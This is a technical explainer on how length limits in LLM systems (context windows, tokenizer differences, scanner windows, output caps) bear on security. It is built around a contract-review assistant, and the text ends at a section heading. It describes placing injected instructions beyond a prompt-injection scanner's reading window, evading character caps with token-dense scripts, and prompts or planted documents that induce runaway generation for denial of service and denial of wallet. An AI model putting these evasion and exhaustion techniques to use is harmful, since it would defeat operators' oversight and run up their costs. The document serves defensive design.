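# Input-length limits as a security boundary for LLM systems

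## Which length limits does an LLM system have, and when does security depend on them?

Every system built on a large language model (LLM) limits how much text it accepts. The model, the web server in front of it, the program that extracts text from uploaded files, the application's own code, and any filter that looks for attacks all impose limits. The limits use different units (bytes, pages, characters, tokens), and most exist for ordinary engineering reasons. They matter for security when someone who writes part of the input has a reason to make it very long, or to put something past the point where a check stops reading.

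A token is the unit of text a model reads, often a word or part of a word. *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, OpenAI's guide to its open-source tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which is six tokens long, with three for the first word. Different models split the same text differently. For example, one OpenAI vocabulary splits "tiktoken" into "t", "ik" and "token", while a newer one splits it into "t", "ikt" and "oken".

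The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one request, usually counting input and output together. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page in its Claude developer documentation, lists what counts toward this limit: the operator's instructions, every message so far, documents, images, tool definitions, the results of tool calls, and the output, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. Newer Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and the rest have 200,000. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text.

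The operator, meaning whoever runs the application, puts instructions in a system prompt, which comes before user and document text in the context. Much of what follows the system prompt is untrusted text, meaning text that an attacker may have written, such as a user message, a web page, a file or a tool result. Prompt injection is untrusted text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or user's. It is possible because the model receives its instructions and the material to work on as a single sequence of tokens.

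One common defence is a scanner, a separate and usually smaller model or filter that checks text for prompt injection before the main model reads it. AWS's security guidance, *Threats and mitigations*, recommends such filters. It warns that a traditional web firewall is not enough and that filtering may require specialised models.

The running example is a law firm's contract-review assistant. Its model has a context window of 200,000 tokens, and its scanner reads 512 tokens. The system prompt takes 2,000 tokens of the context window and the firm reserves 8,000 for the output, which leaves 190,000 for everything else. A typical contract is 100,000 tokens, or about 250 pages at Anthropic's rate for converting tokens to pages. The contract is untrusted text because the other party's lawyers drafted it, and they have a stake in what the review concludes.

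The last figure is much smaller than the others, but it is a familiar size. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, a 2026 comparison of tokenizers, includes a table of model sizes that lists a context of 512 tokens for BERT, a 2018 Google language model, and 200,000 for Anthropic's Claude 2.1, from 2023. A system that pairs a small, cheap model of the older design with a large current one is subject to both limits.

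### The limits one document meets

When a lawyer uploads the contract, the first limit that applies is on its size in bytes. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* gives the maximum as 128 MB for an ordinary request to a model and 500 MB for a file upload. Cloudflare, which sits in front of Anthropic's servers, rejects anything larger before it reaches them. English text averages about four bytes per token, so 128 MB is about 32 million tokens, or 160 times the assistant's context window. A limit of this kind protects the web server but has almost no bearing on whether the text fits the model.

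Next, a program has to extract the text from the file, since a PDF is a description of pages. File size is a poor guide to text length, because a scanned contract can be a huge file with few words in it, and a small compressed file can unpack into a great deal of text. Providers that accept PDFs directly often limit the number of pages. Anthropic allows 600 images or PDF pages per request on its million-token models and 100 on the others. A 250-page contract would exceed the lower limit while using only half of a 200,000-token window, so the firm's application has to extract the text itself and send that instead of the PDF.

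The application then applies its own cap, which developers often write in characters. They can count characters in any programming language without knowing anything about the model. *Context window overflow*, a post on AWS's security blog, gives such caps as one reason an application's context window is often smaller than the model's, along with endpoint settings, API constraints and batch processing.

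The scanner has a scanning window, the maximum number of tokens it can read in one pass. If the text is longer, the code around the scanner determines what happens to the rest. Coverage is the share of the text reaching the main model that the scanner has read. If the main model receives a 100,000-token contract and the scanner reads only the first 512 tokens, coverage is about 0.5%.

Then the application assembles the full request, which has to fit in the context window. The system prompt, the contract and the space reserved for output take up 110,000 tokens, leaving 90,000 for the lawyer's questions, earlier turns and tool results. When a request needs more tokens than the window holds, some services return an error and others drop part of the text.

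The last limit is the output cap, which restricts how many tokens a model can generate in one request. Anthropic's models with million-token context windows can generate up to 128,000. Output shares the window with input, so any space reserved for output is unavailable for input. If an application doesn't reserve that space, it can accept a contract that fills the window and leaves no room for the model's review.

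Real systems do not all use this order, and the order affects which text gets checked. A scanner that runs before file extraction receives the file rather than the text inside it. A character cap on the lawyer's typed question does not limit the length of the attached contract. Tool results arrive while the model is working, after the first round of checks, and may never go through those checks.

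### When a limit is a security boundary

A length limit is a security boundary if a security property fails when the limit is absent, inconsistent or evaded. A limit is absent when, for example, the application caps uploads but not search tool results. It is inconsistent when two components stop processing the input at different points, as the scanner and the main model do in the example. It is evaded when an input passes the check but still has the effect the check was meant to prevent, as when a small file unpacks into a very long text.

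Three properties can depend on length limits in this way.

1. **The service stays available.** Long inputs take more computation than short ones, so a handful of very long documents can slow the assistant for everyone at the firm or run up its bill.
2. **Trusted instructions stay in the context.** All 2,000 tokens of the system prompt have to be in the window when the model writes its answer. If the application makes room by dropping the oldest text, the system prompt is the oldest text.
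3. **The scanner has inspected everything the model reads.** In the terms above, coverage is 100 percent.

Published threat lists cover the first two. OWASP, an open community that writes software security guidance, lists AI resource exhaustion and prompt injection as separate threats in *Input threats*, and AWS has separate headings for context window overflow and indirect prompt injection. Neither list has a heading for text that reaches the model without inspection. This gap is easy to overlook because a team that has installed a scanner can mark prompt injection as handled without checking how much of each document the scanner reads.

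The properties fail independently. The usual contract fits the window with 90,000 tokens to spare, so the system prompt is safe, and a single document of that length is routine work for the service. Yet the model reads more than 99,000 tokens that the scanner did not scan. An ordinary document is enough to cause this, and an attacker would only have to write something in the part the scanner misses.

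Each limit bears on different properties:

| Limit | Counts in | Properties that can depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Request size | Bytes | Availability |
| File extraction | Pages or bytes | Availability; inspection, if scanner and model receive different extracts |
| Application cap | Characters | Availability; instructions in context |
| Scanning window | The scanner's tokens | Inspection |
| Context window | The model's tokens | Instructions in context |
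| Output cap | The model's tokens | Availability; instructions in context, if output displaces input |

Whether a limit is a security boundary also depends on who wrote the text. If a lawyer runs the assistant on her own draft, the 512-token scanning window doesn't matter for security, since she has no reason to inject instructions into her own contract. If the firm uses the same software on the other side's draft, checking it for injected instructions depends on that limit.

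All three conditions concern only length. A scanner can read every token of an attack and still classify it as harmless, and a model can have the whole system prompt in its context and still follow someone else's instructions. Meeting the conditions gives the other defences the input they need.

### Bytes, characters and tokens

The units don't convert at a fixed rate, so a developer can't set one limit and derive the others from it. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the usual rule of thumb, that one token is about four characters or three quarters of a word, but adds that the count varies by model.

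A byte is a unit of storage. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one to four bytes for each Unicode code point, a numbered entry in the international catalogue of characters. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte. A character is roughly what a reader would call a letter or sign, but definitions vary. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, count code points. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Removable and Irreducible*, use grapheme clusters, which group a base letter with its attached marks. They find 4.62 bytes per character in the South Indian language Telugu, whose code points take three bytes each. Two components that both enforce "10,000 characters" may therefore stop at different places in the same text.

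Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur most often in a sample of training text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Strings that were common in the sample therefore become single tokens, while rare ones remain split into fragments, sometimes smaller than one character.

OpenAI counts two short texts with several generations of its vocabularies. One is a long English word and the other is Japanese for "happy birthday":

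| Text | Characters | Bytes | Tokens, r50k_base (GPT-3) | Tokens, cl100k_base (GPT-4) | Tokens, o200k_base (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| antidisestablishmentarianism | 28 | 28 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| お誕生日おめでとう | 9 | 27 | 14 | 9 | 8 |

The English word and the Japanese phrase are almost the same length in bytes. The English word has three times as many characters but takes fewer tokens with every vocabulary. With the oldest vocabulary, it averages more than five characters per token, while the Japanese phrase takes more than one token per character.

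Larger samples show the same thing. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports token counts from nine public tokenizers for 2,009 English sentences and their professional translations into the languages of India. On o200k_base, the same content takes 1.57 times as many tokens in Hindi as in English, 5.01 times as many in Odia, and 13.72 times as many in Santali, written in its Ol Chiki script. On the tokenizer of Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, Santali takes only 1.81 times as many tokens as English.

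The number of tokens per word differs even between languages that use the Latin alphabet. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares eleven tokenizers and finds that they use 1.22 to 1.26 tokens per English word and 1.69 to 3.14 per Yoruba word.

To test whether some languages need more room to express the same thing, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru compressed parallel sentences with a general-purpose compressor, set up so that it did not penalise scripts with longer byte codes. The compressed sizes for the Indian languages in their sample were within 6 percent of English. But Telugu takes 8.29 times as many tokens as English on cl100k_base and 1.93 times as many on o200k_base. The sentences are the same in both measurements, so the fourfold difference comes from the tokenizer.

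Token counts for the same English text also vary between tokenizers. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) reports that the same collection of English news sentences comes to about 84,000 tokens on the tokenizer of the fifth-generation Claude models and 52,000 to 54,000 on six others in current use. The scanner has its own tokenizer. If it resembled those six and the main model were a current Claude, the scanner's 512 tokens of English would be about 800 of the model's. Dividing one component's token count by the other's would then give the wrong coverage, so coverage has to be measured by where in the document the scanner stopped.

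The same text can take a different number of tokens on different models from one provider. Developer Simon Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* quotes Anthropic's estimate that the same input takes 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens on Claude Opus 4.7 as before, depending on the type of content. Willison also relays a figure of about 30 percent more tokens for Sonnet 5 than for Sonnet 4.6. A contract of 150,000 tokens fits comfortably in the context window of the law firm's assistant. After an upgrade that multiplied the count by 1.35, the top of the Opus estimate, the same contract would need 202,500 tokens, more than the entire window.

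The kind of text affects the number of characters per token as much as the language does. Roberts and colleagues ran ten tokenizers over essays, technical papers, code, web pages, financial tables, digits, random identifiers and emoji. For most models, the number of characters per token varied nearly tenfold, and was lowest for emoji and highest for code or essays. When they replaced more and more of an essay's characters at random, the number fell exponentially. A badly scanned contract full of recognition errors would presumably also have fewer characters per token.

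Suppose the firm's developer sets a character cap to keep documents within the 190,000 available tokens. At four characters per token, the cap is 760,000 characters. Arimbur and colleagues report that Hindi and Marathi average about one character per token on cl100k_base, so a Hindi document just under the cap would need around 760,000 tokens, four times the number available. On o200k_base, which needs about a third as many tokens for Hindi, it would still need roughly 250,000. With either tokenizer, the document would pass the check but overflow the context window. An attacker who can choose the text can therefore get past the cap by choosing text that uses more tokens per character.

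A cap in characters can give a guarantee, but an expensive one. With a byte-pair tokenizer that works on the raw text, every token covers at least one byte, and in UTF-8 a character takes at most four bytes. Hence

tokens ≤ bytes ≤ 4 × characters.

To guarantee that a document stays within 190,000 tokens, the developer would have to cap it at 47,500 characters. The usual contract has about 400,000, so that cap would reject nearly everything the assistant is meant to review, and raising it enough to accept those contracts would remove the guarantee. Counting bytes instead helps somewhat, but the safe limit of 190,000 bytes is still less than half the size of the usual contract.

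The remaining option is to count tokens. AWS advises developers to verify the final length after tokenization, including the system prompt and the expected output. This is harder for models without a public tokenizer, which is why Arimbur and colleagues had to leave Claude and Gemini out of their comparison. Anthropic offers a counting service instead, but its *Token counting is in beta* describes the result as an estimate that may differ slightly from the real count. Message formatting and tool definitions also add tokens beyond those in the document. The law firm's application should therefore count the assembled request with the main model's own tokenizer or counting service, and stay far enough below 200,000 tokens to allow for error in the count.

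## What does a long input cost the system that processes it?

A document that fits the context window can still take a lot of computation, memory and money to process, and it can delay other users. Each of these effects grows with length at a different rate.

### Prefill and decoding

A model answers a request in two phases. Prefill processes the whole input and produces the first output token. Decoding then produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) explain in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* why the two phases strain different parts of the hardware. Prefill handles all input tokens in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units of the GPU (the processor that runs the model) busy. A decoding step does much less arithmetic, but it has to read the model's parameters and the request's stored results from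 memory to produce a single token, so memory speed limits how fast decoding runs.

Prefill does two kinds of work in each layer of the model. It multiplies each token's representation, a list of d numbers, by the layer's parameters, which takes the same amount of computation for every token, however long the input is. It also performs attention, which compares each token with every token before it and mixes in information from the relevant ones. Attention takes more computation for a token near the end of a contract than for one near the start, because far more tokens come before it.

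In a dense transformer, the standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, prefill takes roughly

operations ≈ 2Pn + 2n²dL

where P is the number of parameters, n the number of input tokens, d the model's width and L the number of layers. The first term counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. For the second, comparing a token with one predecessor takes d multiplications and d additions in each layer, and mixing in its information takes as many again, which makes 4d operations. An input of n tokens contains about n²/2 such pairs, and 4d × n²/2 × L is 2n²dL. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same estimate per token, 2P + 2ndL.

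Take a model with 70 billion parameters, a width of 8,192 and 80 layers. The two terms are equal when n = P/(dL), or about 107,000 tokens. In quadrillions (10¹⁵) of operations, the work is:

| Input tokens | Linear term | Quadratic term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 14.0 | 13.1 | 27.1 |
| 200,000 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 80.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 140 | 1,311 | 1,451 |

The law firm's usual contract is 100,000 tokens long, so attention would account for nearly half the computation on this model. A document twice as long would take three times as much computation, and a million-token document, if the model accepted it, would take more than fifty times as much.

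The estimate assumes that every layer compares every token with all earlier ones, that attention works at the full width d, and that the system has not processed any part of the input before. It leaves out small operations such as normalisation. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting heart recordings with a language model, instead puts the attention term at 4n²dL, which counts every pair of tokens in both directions even though the model compares each token only with earlier ones. This halves the crossover to about 53,000 tokens. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P counts only those parameters, and attention overtakes the rest of the computation at a shorter input length for the same width and depth.

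The number of operations does not directly determine the running time either. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, processes long inputs faster by moving less data, but the number of comparisons still grows quadratically with input length, as the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out.

Many recent models avoid part of the quadratic computation by changing how attention works. Sliding-window attention compares each token only with a fixed number of recent ones. If all 80 layers of the example model used a window of 4,096 tokens, attention would add only about 8 percent to the linear term, however long the input became. Hybrid models keep full attention in some layers and use a linear method in the rest. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI systems, gives Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 as examples, both with three linear layers for every full-attention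 layer. That ratio divides the quadratic term by four and would move the crossover in the example to about 427,000 tokens. Sparse attention compares each token with a selection of earlier ones from anywhere in the context, which leaves a smaller quadratic term. Longer inputs still require more computation under all of these designs, but the increase is less steep than with full attention.

### The memory a long input occupies

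To avoid repeating the work of prefill at every decoding step, the system stores intermediate results for each token in the context while it serves the request. This store is the KV cache, named after the keys and values that attention computes for each token. The model uses keys to compare tokens and values to mix in their information. The size of the cache is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

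The 2 stands for keys and values. A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. Many models save memory by sharing one set of keys and values among several heads, and the formula counts only the distinct sets. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per value, each token takes 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB. A context of 131,072 tokens takes 40 GiB. The law firm's contract takes about 30 GiB, although its text is about 400 KB.

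Anyone can do the same calculation for open-weight models, because their developers publish these dimensions. Anwar and Keshvadi give 128 KiB per token for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and 56 KiB for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and only four key-value heads. A context of 131,072 tokens would therefore take 16 GiB on the Llama model and 7 GiB on the Qwen model.

Some newer models compress the cache further. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) describes latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token in each layer but requires more arithmetic. With the 512-number vector in its example, the 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter model would need about 80 KiB per token instead of 320. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that a single coding session on DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight model from 2026, could occupy up to 11 GB of cache. Without latent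 attention, the 80-layer model would reach 11 GB after about 34,000 tokens.

Memory often limits how many requests a GPU can serve at once. On the 24 GB card that Anwar and Keshvadi used, Llama's parameters take up roughly 16 GB, which leaves at most 8 GB for cached results. They calculate that this is enough for 15 requests of 4,096 tokens each. A single request of about 61,000 tokens would fill the same space.

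### How one long request delays the others

Providers serve many customers on the same hardware, so a long request also slows down other customers' requests, even when the serving software works correctly.

In the simplest case, a long input delays the requests queued behind it, because many systems run prefills in order of arrival. Wang (2026), in *Taming Request Imbalance*, timed MiniMax-M2.5 on a server with eight GPUs, four of them reserved for prefill. Prefill took about 8.8 seconds for an input of 128K tokens and 0.4 seconds for one of 8K. An 8K request that arrives just after the 128K one therefore waits about 22 times as long as its own prefill takes. Wang's target for the first token was 8 seconds, so one long input could make the next user's request miss it.

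Queues also grow steeply when a system is nearly full. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* measured this on an embedding service, which turns text into numerical vectors for search. A short query took 5.6 milliseconds with no other traffic, 40 milliseconds alongside 106,000 tokens of documents per second, and 200 milliseconds alongside 128,000. That final 21 percent increase in load made the query take five times as long. An attacker can therefore slow down a busy service by supplying only the last part of its load.

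Batching can also cause delay. During decoding, the GPU works on many requests at once and produces one token for each per step, so a long context slows the step for the whole batch. The same study batched a 10K-token request with 128K-token requests. The short request took 8.01 milliseconds per output token alone, 11.08 with one long request and 14.39 with two, a slowdown of 80 percent. Wang expects a larger effect, because a decoding step took 40.3 milliseconds at 128K tokens and 11.0 at 8K, and a mixed batch would run at the slower pace. But Wang timed each length separately on a different system, so the slowdown measured in mixed batches is better evidence of how much long requests delay short ones.

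The remaining cause is eviction from the cache. When the KV cache is full, the system may discard results it has not used recently, and it then has to recompute them or fetch them from slower storage when the affected request continues. In *Token Latency Fairness*, Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) note that a heavy client can push out a light client's results even when the light client is using less than its fair share. They ran one of each on SGLang, a widely used open-source serving engine. The light client waited about three and a half minutes for its first token, 66 times as long as the 3.2 seconds it waited under their own scheduler. However, the heavy client sent more requests and asked for longer outputs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of input length.

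### What reduces the delay

Chunked prefill splits a long prefill into pieces and runs them alongside other requests' decoding steps. Without it, requests already producing output can stall until the whole prefill is done. With a budget of 2,048 tokens per step, the law firm's contract would take at least 49 steps, and other users would keep receiving tokens, though more slowly. The pieces still form one input, since the model compares the tokens in each piece with everything before them.

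Chunked prefill helps the system as a whole. Anwar and Keshvadi note that the long request itself gains nothing, and its first token arrives slightly later. They compared SGLang with vLLM, another popular engine, on the same GPU. Using chunked prefill in both engines eliminated 78 percent of the largest gap in capacity. Mainstream serving software now uses the technique by default, according to *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026).

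Hsieh, Zong and colleagues (2026) found in *FlowPrefill* that splitting a prefill into small pieces wastes capacity, partly because the GPU has to reload the earlier keys and values for each piece, while large pieces again block other requests. Their system can instead pause a prefill between individual operations when a more urgent request arrives. It sustained up to 5.6 times the request rate of existing systems while meeting the same latency targets.

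Chunking also doesn't determine which request the system should process next. *Fairness-Aware and Latency-Controllable Scheduling for Chunked-Prefill LLM Serving* (2026) describes problems with the two obvious choices. If the system processes requests in order of arrival, a long input at the head of the queue can use up the spare capacity of one step after another. If it processes the shortest input first, a steady stream of short requests can indefinitely postpone a long one, such as the law firm's contract review.

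Wang's scheduler ranks requests by how close they are to missing their deadline, with an adjustment that favours short requests. At three requests per second, it met both latency targets for 89.6 percent of requests, compared with 55.8 percent when serving them in order of arrival. At four per second, the figures fell to 47.2 and 29.0 percent. Reordering requests does not reduce the prefill work, so enough long inputs will overload either scheduler.

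Bali and colleagues designed their scheduler to guarantee each client a limit on delay. If a token would take d seconds for a client with its own fair share of the hardware, the scheduler is meant to deliver it within d + δ, where the operator chooses δ. Two earlier fair schedulers even out how much work each client gets over time, but a client can get an even share and still wait very long for one answer. Under those schedulers, the light client waited 28 and 32 times as long for its first token as under the new one.

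Prefix caching saves work when several requests begin with the same text, because the system can store the results for that text once. On Anwar and Keshvadi's GPU, the upper limit would rise from 15 simultaneous requests to 139 if the requests shared the first 90 percent of their input. The saving in a real application depends on how it builds its inputs. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* reports that the cache supplied up to 99 percent of Claude Code's input, but 1 percent or less of the input of a research agent that rearranged its context at each turn.

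The model still has to compare each new token with the cached ones. With C cached tokens and U new ones, the attention work is roughly U(C + U), according to the study, so even a short question about a long contract takes more computation than the same question without the contract. When a contract first arrives, the assistant probably has only the 2,000-token system prompt in its cache, which is about 2 percent of the request. Prefix caching is also little protection against an attacker, who can send text that the system has never processed.

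### Measured latency on commercial models

Commercial providers don't publish enough about their models for outsiders to apply the formulas, but anyone with access can time the responses. Epoch AI measured the time to the first token on two OpenAI and two Anthropic models with inputs of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. It turned reasoning off and asked for a one-word answer, so most of the wait at these lengths should be prefill. It also put a unique number near the start of each request, so the provider could reuse earlier results for at most the first 2,000 or so tokens.

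Epoch fitted a curve to each model's times. The first two columns of figures below follow from those fits, and the last two are Epoch's estimates of the time that another 10,000 tokens would add:

| Model | First token, 100,000-token input | First token, 850,000-token input | Added by 10,000 more at 100,000 | Added by 10,000 more at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3 s | 11.2 s | 0.071 s | 0.216 s |
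| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.9 s | 18.0 s | 0.136 s | 0.324 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8 s | 11.5 s | 0.129 s | 0.129 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 s | 20.1 s | 0.218 s | 0.218 s |

As the input grows, each added token takes the two GPT models more time than the last, while Sonnet's time rises in a straight line. Opus's times were so noisy that they are compatible with anything from a straight line to a curve as pronounced as Terra's. Epoch concludes that the two companies probably designed attention differently. That fits the data, although the times also include network and routing delays and any queue at the provider.

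On Terra's curve, the quadratic part overtakes the linear part at about 690,000 tokens, compared with 107,000 in the dense example. The curve can also change between model versions. Epoch found a quadratic coefficient 59 percent lower for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol, while GPT-6 Astra still showed clear curvature.

The differences hardly matter at the law firm's scale, because any of the four models would produce the first token of its response to a 100,000-token contract within four seconds.

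### Prices and denial of wallet

If the firm calls a provider's model instead of running its own, the provider has to manage the load and the firm pays by the token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's documentation page from October 2026, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens. If the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, the price doubles for the entire request. An input of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, and one more token raises that to $5.44. OpenAI also charges double for long inputs to its cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol ($2, then $4) and GPT-6 Luna ($0.10, then $0.20). In November, Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reported a standard price of $8 for Astra's successor.

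Willison records that Anthropic charged twice as much for Claude Sonnet 4 above 200,000 tokens in August 2025, and dropped the surcharge with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. Anthropic's latest top model, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens across its whole million-token window, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The contrast prompted Epoch to measure latency and matches the resulting curves, though a provider's prices need not follow its costs.

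GPT-6 Astra accepts inputs of up to 922,000 tokens. At the long-input price of $20 per million tokens, an input of that length costs $18.44, and a thousand cost $18,440 before any output. Each is about 3.7 MB of English text, roughly the size of a photograph. A thousand inputs that filled Fable 5.2's window would cost about $8,000.

Denial of wallet is an attack that runs up the victim's usage-based bill. It works when the sender of the text doesn't pay for processing it, as with a free chatbot or an assistant that reads all incoming email. The service can stay fast because the provider has the capacity to handle the load, so the operator may not notice the attack until the bill arrives. An attacker can also run up the bill by prompting long outputs, which cost more per token than inputs.

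A limit on the number of requests does little to contain this cost. OpenAI allows customers on the lowest tier it lists for GPT-6 Astra to send 5,000 requests a minute, which would cost more than $92,000 a minute at maximum length. A separate limit of one million tokens a minute keeps the bill to $20 a minute at the long-input price. On the highest tier the token limit is 40 million a minute, and an attacker who could use all of it would cost the operator $800 a minute. Under these token limits, the thousand requests above would take over 15 hours on the lowest tier and 23 minutes on the highest.

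An application can also be charged many times for the same long document, because it usually sends the whole conversation again at every turn. In a production session that *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* examined, the model processed 166,721 tokens to produce a 151-token action. Providers discount text that is still in their cache. At the prices Epoch AI quotes for Claude Opus 5, storing the law firm's contract in the cache for five minutes costs about 63 cents, and each question within that time costs 5 cents for the cached text. If the lawyer waits longer than five minutes before the next question, the firm pays the 63 cents again. Such pauses are common. In a day of traffic from a coding agent with a five-minute cache, 59 percent of sessions lost their cached context at least once, and the study attributes almost a third of the estimated cost to reprocessing it.

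## Does a cap on input length prevent denial of service?

A cap on input length limits what one request can cost to read. The law firm's assistant accepts at most 192,000 tokens of input, counting the system prompt. At GPT-6 Astra's price that much input costs $1.92, and on the 80-layer example model it would fill about 59 GiB of KV cache. The operator's bill over a day or a month depends on more than that:

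bill = requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The token counts here are averages per request, and the cap bounds only the first. The formula leaves out the work of preparing a document, which the system must do before it can count the tokens, and the scanner's work of checking it, because both happen outside the main model.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the resource-exhaustion entry in its 2025 list of risks to LLM applications, gives a limit on input size as the first of fifteen mitigations. Several of the others, such as rate limits and timeouts, restrict resource use that an input cap does not.

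### Short inputs that produce long outputs

A model keeps writing until it generates an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of its response, or until the software running it stops it. Input length has little effect on when it stops. A user can request a book in one line, and a reasoning model can write thousands of hidden tokens before it answers.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that exploit this and sorts them by what keeps the model writing. In overthinking, the model stays on task and still stops by itself, but it reasons redundantly or elaborates far more than is useful. In unbounded drift, the model no longer reliably stays on task or stops normally, and it may repeat itself in a loop. A very long response can belong to either class, and one can turn into the other. The distinction matters to a defender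 because software can recognise many loops by their repetition, while overthinking looks much like a careful answer to a hard question.

Overthinking can also happen without an attacker. According to the survey, reasoning models may produce long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2 + 3. The survey also finds that most attack research assumes access to the model's internals, so there is less evidence about commercial services, particularly on unbounded drift.

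*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for attackers who know the model's tokenizer but can otherwise only send prompts and read the outputs. It compares two automated attackers, EOGen and RL-GOAL, by their over-generation factor, the number of output tokens divided by the size of the model's context window. EOGen used prompts of only three to seven tokens. Against Phi-3, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, it averaged a factor of 1.39, and 25.2 percent of its trials produced at least twice the context window. RL-GOAL averaged 2.70 and reached that length in 64.3 percent of trials. In 46 percent of RL-GOAL's trials, the model was still generating when it reached the experiment's output limit.

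No plausible input cap would reject a prompt of seven tokens. But the factors probably overstate the danger to a real application. A factor above 1 means generation ran past the context window, which a production server would normally not allow. EOGen's prompts were also the model's entire input, with no system prompt or user's task around them. Results also varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 1.14 around EOGen's average of 1.39.

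Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, measured what such prompts do to a service and its other users. Their attacker, too, sees only the responses, and they assume the service may limit input length, request rate and token use. They found prompts that produced excessively long outputs on commercial services from the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini families. They then sent five attack requests a minute, half the rate limit they describe as typical, to their own service running on 16 GPUs. Response times rose up to 100-fold and throughput fell to as little as 1 percent of normal. In extreme cases the service failed completely. Five requests a minute would not do the same to a large provider, which spreads its traffic over far more hardware, but a law firm that runs its own model on one or two servers is much closer to the tested setup.

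Five requests a minute can do this because the number of requests in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. A 32,000-token response generated at 40 tokens per second takes a little over 13 minutes, so at five arrivals a minute, about 67 requests are in progress at any moment. On average, each is halfway through and holds 16,000 tokens in the cache, for a total of about 325 GiB on the 80-layer model. With an output cap of 1,000 tokens, the same arrival rate would leave about two requests in progress, using a third of a GiB. Cutting the output by a factor of 32 cuts the memory by a factor of about 1,000 because each request holds fewer tokens and finishes sooner.

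The text that prolongs the output can also come from someone who never sends a request. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes documents and code repositories among the possible carriers. On GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the attack made responses up to 31.5 times as long with full access to the model and up to 18.5 times as long in its black-box version. These are maximums, and contract review is a different task. But the scenario fits the law firm, where the other side drafts the document and the firm pays for the response. If a review normally took 2,000 output tokens, a 31.5-fold increase would make it 63,000.

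The firm already reserves 8,000 tokens for output. This limits the damage only if the application also sends that number to the model's server as the maximum output, and only if the maximum includes hidden reasoning. The review could then grow to at most four times its normal length. The output cap limits the firm's bill and protects other users, but it may not protect this lawyer, since the model may use all 8,000 tokens on reasoning and never write the review.

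### Many permitted requests

Capping the input and output of each request does not limit the total number of tokens processed. The simplest way to raise the total is to send many requests. Agents, which call tools and work through a task over many turns, reach high totals even with one user and one task, because the application resends the conversation on each turn.

If the first request has S tokens and each turn adds g more, n turns process

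total input = nS + g × n(n − 1)/2

Suppose the law firm's assistant works through a contract as an agent. It starts with the 2,000-token system prompt and the 100,000-token contract, and every turn adds 3,000 tokens of questions, answers and tool results:

| Turn | Input at this turn | Total input so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,000 | 102,000 |
| 10 | 129,000 | 1,155,000 |
| 20 | 159,000 | 2,610,000 |
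| 30 | 189,000 | 4,365,000 |

All thirty requests stay under the 192,000-token cap. Together they contain 23 times as many tokens as the largest one, although the conversation has only 189,000 tokens of distinct text.

At the Claude Opus 5 prices that Epoch AI quotes, the input for all thirty turns would cost about $3.30 if the prefix cache held throughout, and about $27 if it expired before every turn. The session can continue past turn 30 if the application uses compaction, which frees room by replacing earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. The input cap does not limit how many turns can follow.

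One user request can also lead an agent to call the model again, query outside services, run code, start new cloud workloads or retry a failed step. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, puts the total at "dozens or hundreds of operations". An attacker may cause this, or the agent may just be caught in a loop, and limiting requests to the chat interface does not contain either problem.

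Zhang and colleagues describe attacks on agents that exploit this structure. One adds the attacker's computation to an agent's work while the visible output still looks normal. Another spreads self-copying prompts through a group of agents, which then keep triggering each other. Agents that operate a computer may also start background processes with no clear end. These processes use the server's resources but no tokens, so the operator needs a time limit as well as a token budget.

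### Work before the count

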